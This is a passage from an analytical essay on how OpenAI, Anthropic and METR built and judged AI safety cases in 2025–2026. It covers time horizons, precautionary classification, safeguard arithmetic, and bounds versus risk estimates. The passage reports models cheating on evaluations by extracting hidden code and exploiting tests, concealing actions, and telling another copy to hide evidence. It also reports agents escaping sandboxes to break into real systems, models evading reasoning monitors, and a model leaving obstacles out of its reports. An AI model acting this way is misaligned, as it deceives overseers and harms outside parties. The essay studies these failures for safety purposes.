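The stated intervals leave out some of the error in these measurements. In January 2026 METR revised its task suite, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model had not changed. That 56% increase equals more than two and a half months of progress at one doubling every four months. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained by the same proportion and the threshold stayed at 40 hours, its chance of having passed the threshold would rise from 0.04% to about 0.3%. But a threshold estimated from the old tasks might have to change too.

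Cheating is a larger problem. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and reviewers confirmed 14, which METR marked as failures. This is an optimistic choice for an upper bound on capability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. METR therefore also calculated the horizon with cheating counted as success, which gave about 3 hours 50 minutes. Also removing seven tasks it had found faulty raised the estimate to 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours.

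METR considered even that result far from concerning, and the result's whole interval is below the 20-hour bound. But with the invented threshold and a factor of four, the chance of having passed that threshold rises to about 1.2%, roughly 30 times the original figure.

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on the choice of scoring. METR (2026) tested the model in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The last two columns of the table apply the invented 40-hour threshold to METR's results.

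| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Chance past threshold, factor of 4 | Chance past threshold, factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 8% | 16% |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 62% | 61% |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 99% | About 95% |

The percentages in the middle row are rough because the interval is very lopsided, and those in the last row are calculated as if 270 hours were exact. METR doesn't consider any of the three horizons a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and 270 hours is far beyond what the suite can measure reliably.

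METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, puts Sol below the worst case METR had projected for OpenAI's models by April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this method also puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. But a cautious analyst who wants an upper bound should count cheating as success, and Sol had no margin when scored that way.

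### What METR relied on instead

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities led METR to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

This comparative argument works only if the best existing models were safe. Mythos Preview was one of them, and under the invented threshold it already had at least a 14% chance of being past the danger point. The trend is also weak evidence that a particular model is safe, because the trend is rising towards the threshold and a model exactly on trend can still be the one that crosses it.

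METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had reported incidents in which Sol concealed what it was doing, because a company able to detect these would probably detect more dangerous tendencies too. It warned that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. The incidents already included attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence.

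A month before the Sol report, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment that did not depend on a time horizon. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR asked whether the models could start a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

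Part of the safety claim therefore rests on the companies' ability to find and stop such agents. In one test, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But with access to the researcher's notes as well, the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It also acknowledged that any of the companies could have withdrawn from the exercise without the public knowing.

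METR has also reviewed developers' own risk assessments. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the evidence in Anthropic's February report would probably not have persuaded it that the risk from automated research was very low. METR still agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research. A developer doesn't have this kind of evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

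By the autumn METR was measuring the speed-up directly, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

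Anthropic's threshold for faster progress is also a doubling. If METR's best estimate is a median, there is about an even chance that the pace had reached that level, although the threshold also requires automation to be a plausible cause. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Cotra as saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the models of mid-July, says only that this is plausible. It still agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

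Both of METR's judgements can be right if the failure threshold is well above Anthropic's capability threshold, which is meant to give early warning. The relevant margin is then the distance between the two thresholds, which nobody has measured. METR's threshold of a tenfold speed-up doesn't establish that distance, because it refers to how much faster researchers work with AI than without it, while Anthropic's refers to the overall pace of progress. Outsiders also have to trust METR's reading of the evidence, since Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

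METR has since extended its time-horizon tests with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that models still lack some of the judgement that research requires, but nobody has established how much of it a model would need to be dangerous.

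## How OpenAI and Anthropic justified deployment in 2025 and 2026

By the summer of 2026, METR could no longer measure a clear margin for the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic had met a similar difficulty in biology a year earlier, and both responded with precautionary classification. Under this approach, a developer that cannot show that a model is below a capability threshold treats it as if it were above and applies the corresponding safeguards. The developer then has to show that the safeguards work, instead of proving that the model is incapable of harm.

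OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and European rules, describes OpenAI's existing practice of treating models as past a threshold when it cannot rule that out, even without direct evidence. The framework also acknowledges that some of OpenAI's tests can rule out a dangerous capability but cannot establish that a model has one. Many scores are therefore inconclusive, and under the precautionary approach a model with an inconclusive score counts as dangerous.

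OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model at the High threshold to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it is released. A model at the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

Whether safeguards are sufficient also depends on the size of the harm. The governance framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework sets for severe harm, so safeguards that are sufficient under one framework may not be sufficient under the other.

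### OpenAI's decisions, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied the precautionary approach to ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, and then to GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High, its category for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, although it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could do so.

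The danger in both cases was that a person would ask the model for help, so the decision to deploy relied on the assumption that the safeguards would stop the model from helping. OpenAI also tested GPT-5's reasoning version with known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The model responded safely to 99.5% of those about non-violent crime. That result is weak evidence of how the model would respond to jailbreaks about biology, and the test didn't measure its responses to new jailbreaks.

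Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg that in December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a High risk, and intended to rely on layered safeguards. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI has since described the layers as trained refusals, classifiers that look for misuse in real time, and later detection of misuse that got through. All of these layers are based on the assumption that the threat is a malicious user.

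In July 2026, the threat came from the models themselves. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Tests before deployment had missed these failures, and the company paused access to the model. That month, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test also escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

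OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development only for models at Critical. OpenAI first gave that designation to Astra, which played no part in the break-in, so by the company's own classification the agents that reached Hugging Face were below Critical. The break-in caused far less harm than the framework defines as severe, but it showed that a model below Critical could attack a real company from inside a test.

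On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. This classification had more immediate consequences than GPT-5's because it applied to work inside the company. OpenAI tightened security around the model and slowed its development. Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason.

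OpenAI disclosed on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Given this direct evidence, OpenAI designated the model Critical. The classification had been a precaution for 25 days, but it was now a best estimate and no longer gave the safety case any margin.

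### What the release of Astra assumed

OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, both from malicious users and from the model taking harmful actions nobody authorised. Its safeguards against malicious users were refusals, classifiers, stricter limits for higher-risk accounts, and initially restricting the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. To address unauthorised actions, the company relied on alignment training and on monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop a task.

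The table lists the main assumptions in this argument and which way each is likely to err.

| Assumption | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|
| Astra is at Critical | Conservative on 7 August, a best estimate by 1 September |
| Ordinary users could get the performance measured with advanced cyber access | Conservative, because the standard product has tighter limits |
| OpenAI can tell which accounts are higher-risk | Optimistic if a skilled attacker looks like an ordinary customer |
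| Jailbreaks found by testers resemble the ones attackers will use | Optimistic if attackers find new ones |
| The model behaves in use as it did in alignment tests | Optimistic if it suspected a test |
| Monitors catch harmful actions that alignment training did not prevent | A best estimate, with little data from real use |

The conservative assumptions are about the model's capabilities rather than the effectiveness of its safeguards, where the assumptions are most likely to be optimistic.

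The alignment results depended heavily on the choice of test. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test with tempting but forbidden targets and ran it without active cyber safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI had reduced the behaviour it tested for, but Astra's clean record did not hold in AISI's September simulation, where the conditions were different.

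Caution about misuse can also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would prevent some legitimate work to fix vulnerabilities. If attackers have access to other capable models, a restriction that delays defenders could increase the total risk even as it reduces the risk from Astra.

### Anthropic's thresholds and Risk Reports

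Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with AI Safety Level 3 safeguards as a precaution. It had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models. The safeguards included classifiers to block help with such weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic also argued that Opus 4 did not need the next level of safeguards because it lacked the capabilities that would require them.

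The case for Opus 5.5 has the same structure. It relies on safeguards for known chemical and biological weapons (a threshold Anthropic calls CB-1) and on the model's inability to help create novel ones (CB-2). Assuming the model has reached CB-1 cannot understate its capability at that level, but claiming it has not reached CB-2 could.

Anthropic estimates the misalignment risk that a model poses with its safeguards in place. Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026, it has published these estimates in regular Risk Reports. In a 2025 pilot report, it judged that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk that Opus 4 would sabotage work or evade control in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe.

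The pilot report relied heavily on two general assumptions, neither of which was conservative. Anthropic was moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals. This was a best estimate, whereas a conservative analyst would have assumed that the model had such goals and asked whether anything would stop it. Anthropic was also moderately confident that the model could not carry out complex sabotage without being caught, but this inability claim is optimistic if the model hid its abilities in tests. Anthropic did not consider these assumptions sufficient on their own, so it also examined the most likely routes to harm separately. The company's February 2026 Risk Report allowed that capabilities can change suddenly as models grow, in which case any estimate based on earlier models would also be optimistic.

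In its system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk "low", up from "very low" for Opus 5. Reporting the increase is better than repeating a reassuring phrase, but a reader can't tell from the labels alone whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold, or how much higher it could go before Anthropic would withhold a model.

That last question matters more because of another change in February. Axios reports that Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. A precautionary classification protects people only if the developer acts differently when its safeguards prove inadequate. OpenAI's framework still rules out releasing a High or Critical model with inadequate safeguards, but OpenAI's own leaders decide whether the safeguards are adequate.

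### When safeguards have to carry the argument

A simple calculation shows what changes when a developer treats a model as dangerous. Let \(p\) be the probability that the model is dangerous, \(f\) the share of harmful attempts that get past the safeguards, and \(H\) the yearly harm that a dangerous model would cause without them. The expected harm is

\[
R = p \times f \times H.
\]

In an inability argument, the developer shows that \(p\) is small and may assume that the safeguards do nothing (\(f = 1\)). In a precautionary argument, the developer assumes that the model is dangerous (\(p = 1\)) and has to show that \(f\) is small.

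Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its model is dangerous, and a dangerous model without safeguards would cause expected harm \(H\). Without safeguards, the expected harm is \(0.01H\). If the developer assumes the model is dangerous and adds safeguards that miss 8.5% of attempts, it can claim only that expected harm is at most \(0.085H\). The safeguards reduce the actual expected harm to \(0.00085H\), but the bound in the safety case is 8.5 times higher than the \(0.01H\) from the inability argument.

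The 8.5% comes from OpenAI's tests of Astra, which refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. It is not a good estimate of \(f\), which could be lower because classifiers may block some of the requests that the model accepts, or higher because attackers can try again. If ten attempts at the same request were independent, at least one would get past Astra's refusals 59% of the time.

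An error in \(f\) also matters more as models improve. Safeguards that miss one attempt in 100 might be adequate for a model that helps a novice with a known attack, but would be less adequate for one that can plan and carry out a new attack by itself, because \(H\) is larger. A developer that keeps its safeguards equally effective from one model to the next may therefore be accepting more risk.

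A developer can score a model's ability on a fixed set of tasks, but a safeguard's strength depends on who is trying to defeat it. When the model itself might be the attacker, each improvement in the model can also weaken the safeguard.

### Safety cases before training

On 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings complexity that developers did not anticipate.

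The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three technical parts:

- In alignment training, developers avoid rewarding a model for cheating. They check training tasks with AI agents and by hand, and set limits on how often a model may recognise a test before they block the run.
- For containment, they attack their own sandboxes with versions of the model taken from the training run, to find gaps before the model does. They also store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
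- Live monitoring should miss as few harmful actions as possible, alert someone on call and pause a run automatically before it does harm.

OpenAI also recommends that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If graders rewarded reasoning that looked good, the model might learn to hide what it was doing, leaving monitors with less evidence. Alignment training could therefore damage monitoring, even though the two are supposed to support each other.

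Under OpenAI's proposed principles for training frontier AI safely, several senior people would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The reviewers would include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Those in charge of the run would be accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. Giving several people a veto is more cautious than giving it to one, but the benefit is smaller if the reviewers all rely on the same evidence or want the run to go ahead.

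The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, and mostly list required controls. A safety case also needs a claim about how much risk remains with the controls in place, and an argument for that claim. Without these, a company could meet every requirement and still not know whether the training run was safe. The design rules that safety cases replaced in other industries had the same weakness.

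By November, OpenAI had made part of the proposal compulsory internally. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. A central system called Control Room gives each job an identifier, and a model cannot produce output without authorization from Control Room. If someone stops the job, the model stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request for frontier research until it is working again. This design is conservative because the most likely result of a fault is lost work.

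### How the layers change from training to release

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It names four layers: model alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. Their importance depends on what the model can access.

During research, OpenAI relies most on containment. Frontier models in training can no longer access the live internet and run behind several barriers. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the company concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that it could not rely on a sandbox alone.

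When OpenAI's staff start using a model, they may give it access to the internet, internal messages, code and infrastructure. Containment is less effective at this stage, so the company relies more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring. After public release, it must also protect against misuse by a very large number of people.

This order is sensible, but it may reduce the number of strong layers as a model's access grows. It also makes alignment tests during training especially important. If a model behaves well in a sandbox only because the sandbox looks like a test, OpenAI could reduce the model's containment based on misleading evidence.

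### Whether the layers fail independently

OpenAI calls its approach defence in depth. Suppose alignment fails to prevent a harmful attempt in 10% of runs, containment fails in 5% and monitoring fails in 10%. If the three failures are independent, all of them happen together in

\[
0.10 \times 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.0005
\]

of runs, or one in 2,000. But suppose that 2% of runs take place in a badly protected environment, where each layer fails 90% of the time. If the average failure rate of each layer stays the same, all three now fail in about 1.5% of runs, which is 30 times as often. The figures are invented, but the incidents of 2026 suggest that developers should worry about this kind of environment.

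| Incident | Containment | What the models did | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Agents escaped their sandbox | Broke into systems at Hugging Face | Did not prevent the break-in |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A model in training reached the internet | Contacted an outside chatbot | Raised an alert within 15 minutes |
| Anthropic, disclosed in July | A mistake left tests connected to the internet | Broke into real organisations | Anthropic found the break-ins afterwards |

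In July, several of OpenAI's protections were weak in the cybersecurity evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident. The company admitted in August that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not covered all runs in which models used tools. Testers also have reasons to reduce safeguards in such evaluations, so that they can see what a model is capable of. OpenAI reports that, based on later tests, its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company had strong enough protections but was not using them in the evaluation.

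Anthropic's break-ins had a different cause. The models had been told they were in a simulation, so they may not have realised they were attacking anyone real. One mistake about the environment removed the containment and made harmful actions look harmless to the models. A calculation that treated containment and alignment as independent would have left out that connection.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that every major AI lab had reported recent cyber incidents, which would normally include Google and Meta. It also reports Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevent the misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic said this less than three weeks after disclosing its own break-ins.

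The September incident went better because monitoring still worked after containment failed and OpenAI's model reached the internet. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The incident shows that the layers do not always fail together, but not how often they do, because an incident in which both failed might never be discovered. The known incidents therefore probably make monitoring look more reliable than it is.

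The number of incidents is also in dispute. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. These incidents may vary greatly in seriousness, but if even a small share involved failed isolation, a safety case would need strong evidence before assuming that a test environment was closed.

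OpenAI has tried to make its barriers more independent. It designed its new network controls so that defeating one of them does not give a model access to the internet. It also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. This might help safeguards keep pace with capabilities, but it could also create a new shared weakness, because the model under test and the model guarding it might have the same blind spots if they were trained similarly.

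### What OpenAI's replay of the break-in can show

OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems.

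Under OpenAI's rules, staff have 30 minutes to establish that an alert of the most serious type is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. Following this procedure would have stopped the agents about an hour after they escaped, with at least 29 hours to spare. Even if staff had responded ten times more slowly, they would have had more than a day left.

The replay is therefore good evidence that the new system can recognise this sequence of actions early enough, but weaker evidence that it would catch the next incident. OpenAI expanded its monitoring because of this break-in, so its designers knew what had happened, and the resulting system could still miss an incident that looks different. The recorded agents also could not react to the monitor, whereas live agents might hide their reasoning or move faster if they suspected they were being watched.

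A replay doesn't test how staff respond to alarms either. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 runs a week and wrongly flags one in 1,000, a rate invented for illustration. Staff would have to deal with 100 false alarms a week, each within 30 minutes, and might begin to dismiss them. A system designed to miss as little as possible will usually produce more false alarms. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered, which gives a company a reason to cover less.

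The September incident was a better test because nobody knew about it in advance. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes after the system raised it, while the training run was still under way. But this is only one success, and if detections were independent, a monitor that caught only half of all escapes would still have a 50% chance of catching the first one.

### The models after Astra

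OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October 2026. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI held the model back rather than argue that monitors would catch what alignment training had failed to prevent, which fits its earlier statement that monitoring cannot replace good alignment.

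OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and again classified the model as Critical in cybersecurity. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the new model ran its own code on test targets in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, but failed to break into any fully protected target. OpenAI tightened the default limits so much that the model is less useful than its predecessor for permitted security work.

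Some of the evidence for the safeguards had weakened. In early tests, GPT-6.2 Astra resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals in response. The model was also more likely to leave out obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of recognising tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes a further OpenAI finding that the model was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

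These results bear on whether the layers fail independently, because a more capable model may be better at escaping containment, recognising alignment tests and hiding from monitors. Each layer can then weaken for the same reason, even if the layers share no software or staff. Multiplying failure rates measured on an older model would make the new one look safer than it is.

OpenAI has asked outsiders to check some of these assumptions. In November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and it says these agreements complement its safety cases. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will spend four months testing four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not encourage them to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not lead them to do so, that they have not tried it during internal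 use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt.

The claim about detection supports the others, because a lack of observed subversion in tests and internal use is much less reassuring if the models can hide their reasoning. Apollo will publish its conclusions and limitations, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence. thezvi argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

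Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in a proposal covered on 1 December. They want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). For the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Companies would need this proof to develop the model further, as well as to release it.

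OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without moving closer to the limit. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

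## Whether a bound or a risk estimate makes the stronger argument

A company that has to prove its safeguards are adequate can argue that the risk is no higher than a deliberately pessimistic figure, or it can estimate the risk and say how uncertain the estimate is. Both arguments can use the same evidence, but they fail in different ways and help with different decisions.

| | Bound | Risk estimate |
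|---|---|---|
| What it proves if the premises hold | The risk is no higher than the stated figure | How likely harm is, and how uncertain that is |
| What happens if a premise is false | The true risk may exceed the figure by any amount | The figure is wrong, by a little or a lot depending on the premise |
| What an outsider can check | Whether the assumed case really is pessimistic | The arithmetic, but often not the inputs |
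| How someone could steer it | Leave out a bad case, or remove conservatism until the result passes | Shade several inputs slightly in the same direction |
| Which decisions it supports | Whether to go ahead | Whether to go ahead, and which safeguards to choose |

Neither a bound nor a risk estimate covers a danger that nobody thought of. The bound holds only for the cases on a list, and the estimate adds up only those cases.

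An analyst can easily understate a risk estimate because its inputs multiply. If they set each of four inputs 30% below the value they believe, the product is about a quarter of what it should be, though each input may look reasonable by itself.

Analysts can bias a bound towards passing even when they are honest. The Safety Directors Forum advises them to look hard for unnecessary conservatism when a dose is just above a threshold, for example between 20 and 40 mSv when the threshold is 20, but to leave a well-supported result of 19 alone. Both pieces of advice are sensible, but analysts who follow them re-examine failures more than passes. Suppose the properly cautious dose is exactly at the threshold, so that an analysis has an even chance of passing. If analysts independently redo only the failures, once each, 75% of cases will pass.

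### When a bound is enough

A bound lets an analyst avoid probabilities that nobody could defend. For example, there is little data on how often a future AI model will try to escape from a test environment. A developer who assumes that it will try every time doesn't need that data, as long as the environment would contain the model.

American regulators licensed reactors on similar reasoning for years. According to the NRC (1999), nobody systematically calculated the probability of a serious reactor accident until 1975, so many of its rules came from experience, testing, expert judgement and engineering margins. The NRC considered caution one of the main strengths of this approach, because it made people ask what would happen if they were wrong.

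A bound that passes easily is also simple to review. If the pessimistic figure is 100 times below the limit, a reviewer who thinks the analyst understated two multiplied inputs by a factor of nine each can still accept the conclusion without working out the right values.

The Safety Directors Forum's guide illustrates this with a variation on its example of the store for self-heating radioactive packages. Suppose that a release from overheated packages would have fairly minor consequences, and that the store would easily meet its safety criteria even if one occurred. The assessors could then assume that packages release material whenever the ventilation fails. They would not learn whether a release was possible, but the safety case wouldn't depend on the answer. Under the guide, they need only record the assumption as a possible conservatism, since it could distort later risk estimates.

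Few bounds on AI risk pass so easily. The most capable models now get top scores on many of the tests that once showed a wide margin of safety, and nobody knows the worst an attacker could do with these models.

### What a failed bound leaves open

In the guide's main version of the store example, the bound failed, and the assessors asked for an extra fan that the store turned out not to need. The specialists had taken four weeks to reply that they could not prove there would be no release. The assessors then spent several more weeks on an analysis that assumed there would be one, and found the risk uncomfortably high even with the fan. Operators would also have had to accept awkward restrictions on fan maintenance and practise a new emergency procedure every year.

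No one went back to the specialists until then, and they had put minimal effort into their first answer. The guide blames the wasted work partly on poor communication, but the form of the answer made the problem worse. "We cannot prove that a release cannot occur" is true whether the chance of a release is 1% or 90%. If the specialists had given even a rough probability, and said how little work it was based on, the assessors might have seen that a better thermal model was worth more than a fan.

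OpenAI used similar wording about Astra in August 2026, less than a month before it designated the model Critical based on direct evidence. Because this kind of statement preceded a false alarm in one case and a real danger in the other, readers can infer little from it alone about how worried to be.

Bounds can also hide which danger is largest. Suppose a developer's best estimates of yearly harm are 2 units from misuse and 6 from a model acting on its own. Conservative assumptions multiply the first estimate by 50 and the second by 5, giving bounds of 100 and 30. Judging by the bounds, halving misuse harm would prevent 50 units and halving harm from the model would prevent 15. By the best estimates, the reductions are 1 and 3, so a developer who relied on the bounds and could add only one safeguard would choose the wrong one.

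Caution about one danger can even create another. The guide describes a tank for self-heating radioactive liquid, which designers fitted with four coils so that it could cool the hottest liquid expected. The coils cooled the liquid too much, so operators shut off two of them. Apparently nobody considered at the time that a disused coil might leak and fill with radioactive liquid, which would flow out past the shielding when someone reopened the coil. A later safety review found the problem before it caused harm.

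### What a risk estimate adds

Murray and colleagues argue that a company that measures only capabilities cannot know how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they reduce it enough. Their nine models of cyberattacks instead estimate the risk itself. Seven of the nine gave a higher total risk with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. More attackers, more attempts, higher success rates and greater damage all contributed to the increase, and no single factor accounted for most of it across the scenarios.

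Unlike a bound on total damage, the models can also help defenders decide where to concentrate. Of the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, AI appeared to help most with three: getting into a system, running malicious code there and doing the final damage.

Estimated risk was much higher still for an AI that could do every task in the study's two benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 has since solved every challenge that Anthropic uses from one of them, Cybench, so the higher estimates may now be closer to the actual risk.

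A risk estimate can also show which evidence is worth collecting. Suppose a risk is the product of three independent lognormal inputs, whose 95th percentiles are 2, 2 and 8 times their medians. The 95th percentile of the risk is then about 10 times its median. Measuring either of the first two inputs exactly would reduce that ratio to 9, while measuring the third exactly would reduce it to 2.7. A developer with money for one study should therefore spend it on the third input, even if the others are easier to measure.

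### How much of the estimate is judgement

The inputs to these AI risk models are mostly opinions. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine accepted. Those experts gave estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. To produce estimates at scale, the researchers used five simulated experts, each of them Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a different job description. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

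In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, so two estimates that are each 70% lower give a product about one-eleventh as large. In some cases, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates.

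The humans' estimates also had problems. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was only a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Experts whose views were far from the group's should usually have given wider ranges, but some did not. The correlation between the width of an expert's range and the expert's distance from the group average varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

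The reported risk also depends on which summary of the resulting distribution an analyst chooses. In the human experts' results, the mean total risk was above the 75th percentile. If the distribution was roughly lognormal, the mean was at least 2.5 times the median, so reporting the mean instead of the median could change the estimate by that factor, though both would be accurate summaries.

Averaging more experts' estimates reduces error less when the experts tend to make the same mistakes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate the probability of different levels of harm over five years from 24 kinds of AI risk, using one scale so that the risks are easier to compare. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, because they have read the same papers and lack the same data, the average of 272 estimates still has 71% of the typical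 error of a single estimate, compared with 6% if the errors were independent.

### From a 3% chance of scheming to a 0.25% risk

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has estimated what it would take to make a strong safety case for AI that outperforms top human experts. He guesses that a 0.25% chance of existential catastrophe over a company's lifetime would be roughly acceptable. Such an AI could cause a catastrophe by scheming. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 15% chance that the available evidence will turn out to be very reassuring, and even then he would put the probability of scheming at about 3%.

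To get from 3% to 0.25%, a developer would need more evidence. Bayes' rule shows how much:

\[
\frac{0.03}{0.97} \div LR = \frac{0.0025}{0.9975}
\quad\Rightarrow\quad LR \approx 12.3,
\]

where \(LR\), the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the evidence is if the AI is not scheming than if it is. Greenblatt gives the ratio as 13 to 1.

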